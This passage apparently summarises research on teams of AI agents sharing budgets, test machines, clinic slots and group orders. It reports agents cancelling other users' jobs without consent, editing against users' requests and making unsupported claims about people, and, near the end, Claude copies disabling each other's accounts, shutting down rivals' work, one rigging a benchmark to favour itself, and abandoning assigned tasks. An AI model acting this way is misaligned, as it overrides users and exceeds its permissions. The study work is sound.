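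In one scenario, four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. All the jobs started automatically and needed about 15 hours at their planned speed. If no agent intervened, they would together use 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in just over five hours, when most were about a third done. Slowing every job equally would make them all miss the morning deadline, so somebody had to choose which jobs to stop so that others could finish. One user had 40 jobs for an important review on Monday, which needed 72 million tokens. Another, whose project needed 90 million, had written that Friday would be fine.

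Across 25 scenarios, coordinators running Claude Opus 5 achieved an average of 64 per cent of the greatest possible value, compared with 30 per cent for teams whose agents could message one another and 7 per cent for teams whose agents could not. The corresponding averages for Claude Sonnet 5 were 32, 12 and 2 per cent.

Agents in larger teams were less likely to act on a job. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did so fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues found that low participation, late starts and especially spending on jobs that never finished accounted statistically for much of the larger teams' lower scores. Unlike the agents that drained a common reserve, these agents mostly did too little, and the budget ran out because few of them stopped any jobs.

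The remedy in this setting was a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Both kinds raised the score at every team size. Leads told to rank jobs by value per unit of budget outperformed the coordinator in groups of four and eight. But the comparison was uneven, because the lead was told to spend the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, whereas the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done as well.

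The score also measures total value, not fairness. In the example, the best plan might well give nothing to the user who could wait until Friday, and an even split of the budget could leave all four users with nothing. Equal shares of a network link are useful because a flow can do something with half the bandwidth, whereas a job given half the tokens it needs may accomplish nothing.

### An order of priority matters more than a lead

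In a second setting, each of four users wanted a change to a shared program tested and merged before a release. In the hardest of the three scenarios, a single test machine was available for 105 minutes, and the four changes together needed 130, so the best plan was to merge three and drop the least important.

Across the three scenarios, teams merged changes worth 81 per cent (Opus 5) and 78 per cent (Sonnet 5) of the best plan's value, compared with 92 and 93 per cent for the coordinator. When a team merged two changes, the more valuable one went first in 19 to 49 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a random order. The table gives results for the hardest scenario, as percentages of the best plan's value.

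| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 79 | 79 |
| One agent per user | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team that knows the release manager's order, no lead | 97 | 67 |
| The same, and the last change in the order stands down | 83 | 95 |
| Team with the order and a lead that drops the last change | 95 | 96 |

Adding a lead without guidance made the teams worse, so the benefit did not come from having someone in charge. An order of priority helped one model's teams when it came with an explicit decision to drop the last change, and helped the other's without that decision. The last three rows come from only four or five runs each, so the differences among them may be due to chance. The coordinator never received the release manager's order, so the table can't show that a team with the order would beat a coordinator that also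 had it.

### A rule that agents knew but did not apply

The third setting was a fully booked clinic with 17 to 52 callers, each with an agent. To get an urgent patient seen that day, an agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient. The clinic's written procedure called for this, but many agents did not do it. When Opus 5's agents failed to get an urgent patient a same-day appointment, they had usually booked a later day. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered an alternative such as the waiting list or advice on self-care.

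Success also depended on how the agents received the information. In one scenario, a man on the blood thinner warfarin needs a same-day blood test because he has started taking an antibiotic. In the easier version, he explains this himself. In the harder one, he asks only to move next week's routine test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic to a different agent while calling about her inhaler.

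When the facts were scattered in this way, teams of every model did worse than the coordinator. GPT-5.6-sol's team succeeded with 56.9 per cent of urgent patients, while its coordinator succeeded with 92.6 per cent. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 92.8 and 96.8 per cent. But missing information doesn't explain all the failures. For 80 per cent of the patients that Opus 5's teams failed in the scattered version, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end.

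Opus 5's teams did worse when the agents could message each other. In matched runs, they succeeded with 69.5 per cent of patients with messaging and 81.0 per cent without it. In both versions, agents could pass on information by writing notes on patients' records.

The most effective remedy was to instruct every agent to offer only same-day visits to patients who needed them, to act on information about a patient even when it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, above their coordinators' 84.3 and 74.2 per cent, though the coordinators again lacked the new instructions. Paliskara and colleagues had also selected clinic scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well, which favours the coordinator in the original comparison.

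### Overriding other users

The tool for managing the overnight budget let any agent cancel any job. Agents running GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, on average 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Agents running Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and those running Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its decisions against human judgments.

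Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. This is expected, since stopping some jobs was the only way to finish others. An agent that cancelled a neighbour's work was in effect setting priorities, but the neighbour had no say in them. Total value can therefore improve while individual users have good reason to complain, and a developer who chose agents by total value alone would favour the ones that interfere.

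In the fourth setting, interference had no such benefit. Groups of 4 to 16 assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user made a particular request. For example, a man with coeliac disease asked for two plain side dishes to leave more of a $92 budget for his colleagues. Coordinators honoured such requests about twice as often as teams did. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, an agent made at least one edit that went against the request. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent also made an unsupported claim about a person.

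Many requests failed because they arrived too late. In nearly every completed run, the assistant that placed the order either belonged to the user who had made the request or had been sent a message about it. But assistants received messages only after finishing their current turn, so the request reached that assistant before it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. Teams honoured 56 to 68 per cent of the requests that arrived in time and 19 to 36 per cent of the others.

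Written rules against editing other people's items and ordering too early helped, but the teams still honoured fewer requests than their coordinators did. The share of requests honoured rose from 44 to 58 per cent for Opus 5's teams and from 37 to 61 per cent for Sonnet 5's, compared with 88 and 75 per cent for their coordinators. Over 90 per cent of the edits that overrode another user's items still came before any message from that user's assistant.

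A check in the ordering platform worked better. Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs in which Claude teams had failed. The first row of the table shows how many succeeded just from being run again.

| Change to the repeated run | Opus 5 honours request | Sonnet 5 honours request |
|---|---|---|
| none | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| nobody can order with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
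| the same, plus notes on items and sign-off by each assistant | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The lead helped a lot with the overnight budget but made almost no difference here. It had the authority to place the order but didn't have to read its messages first. The platform check, like fair queueing, does not rely on agents to follow a rule, but it needs someone who controls the platform and knows which step to block.

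Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program in a shared workspace, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked out the others or the conflict was still unsettled after four hours.

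With the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes one agent first locked out the others and then restored their access. Anthropic also found that more capable agents were not reliably more cooperative and could use force sooner. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The other two agents conceded, abandoning the tasks their users had set.
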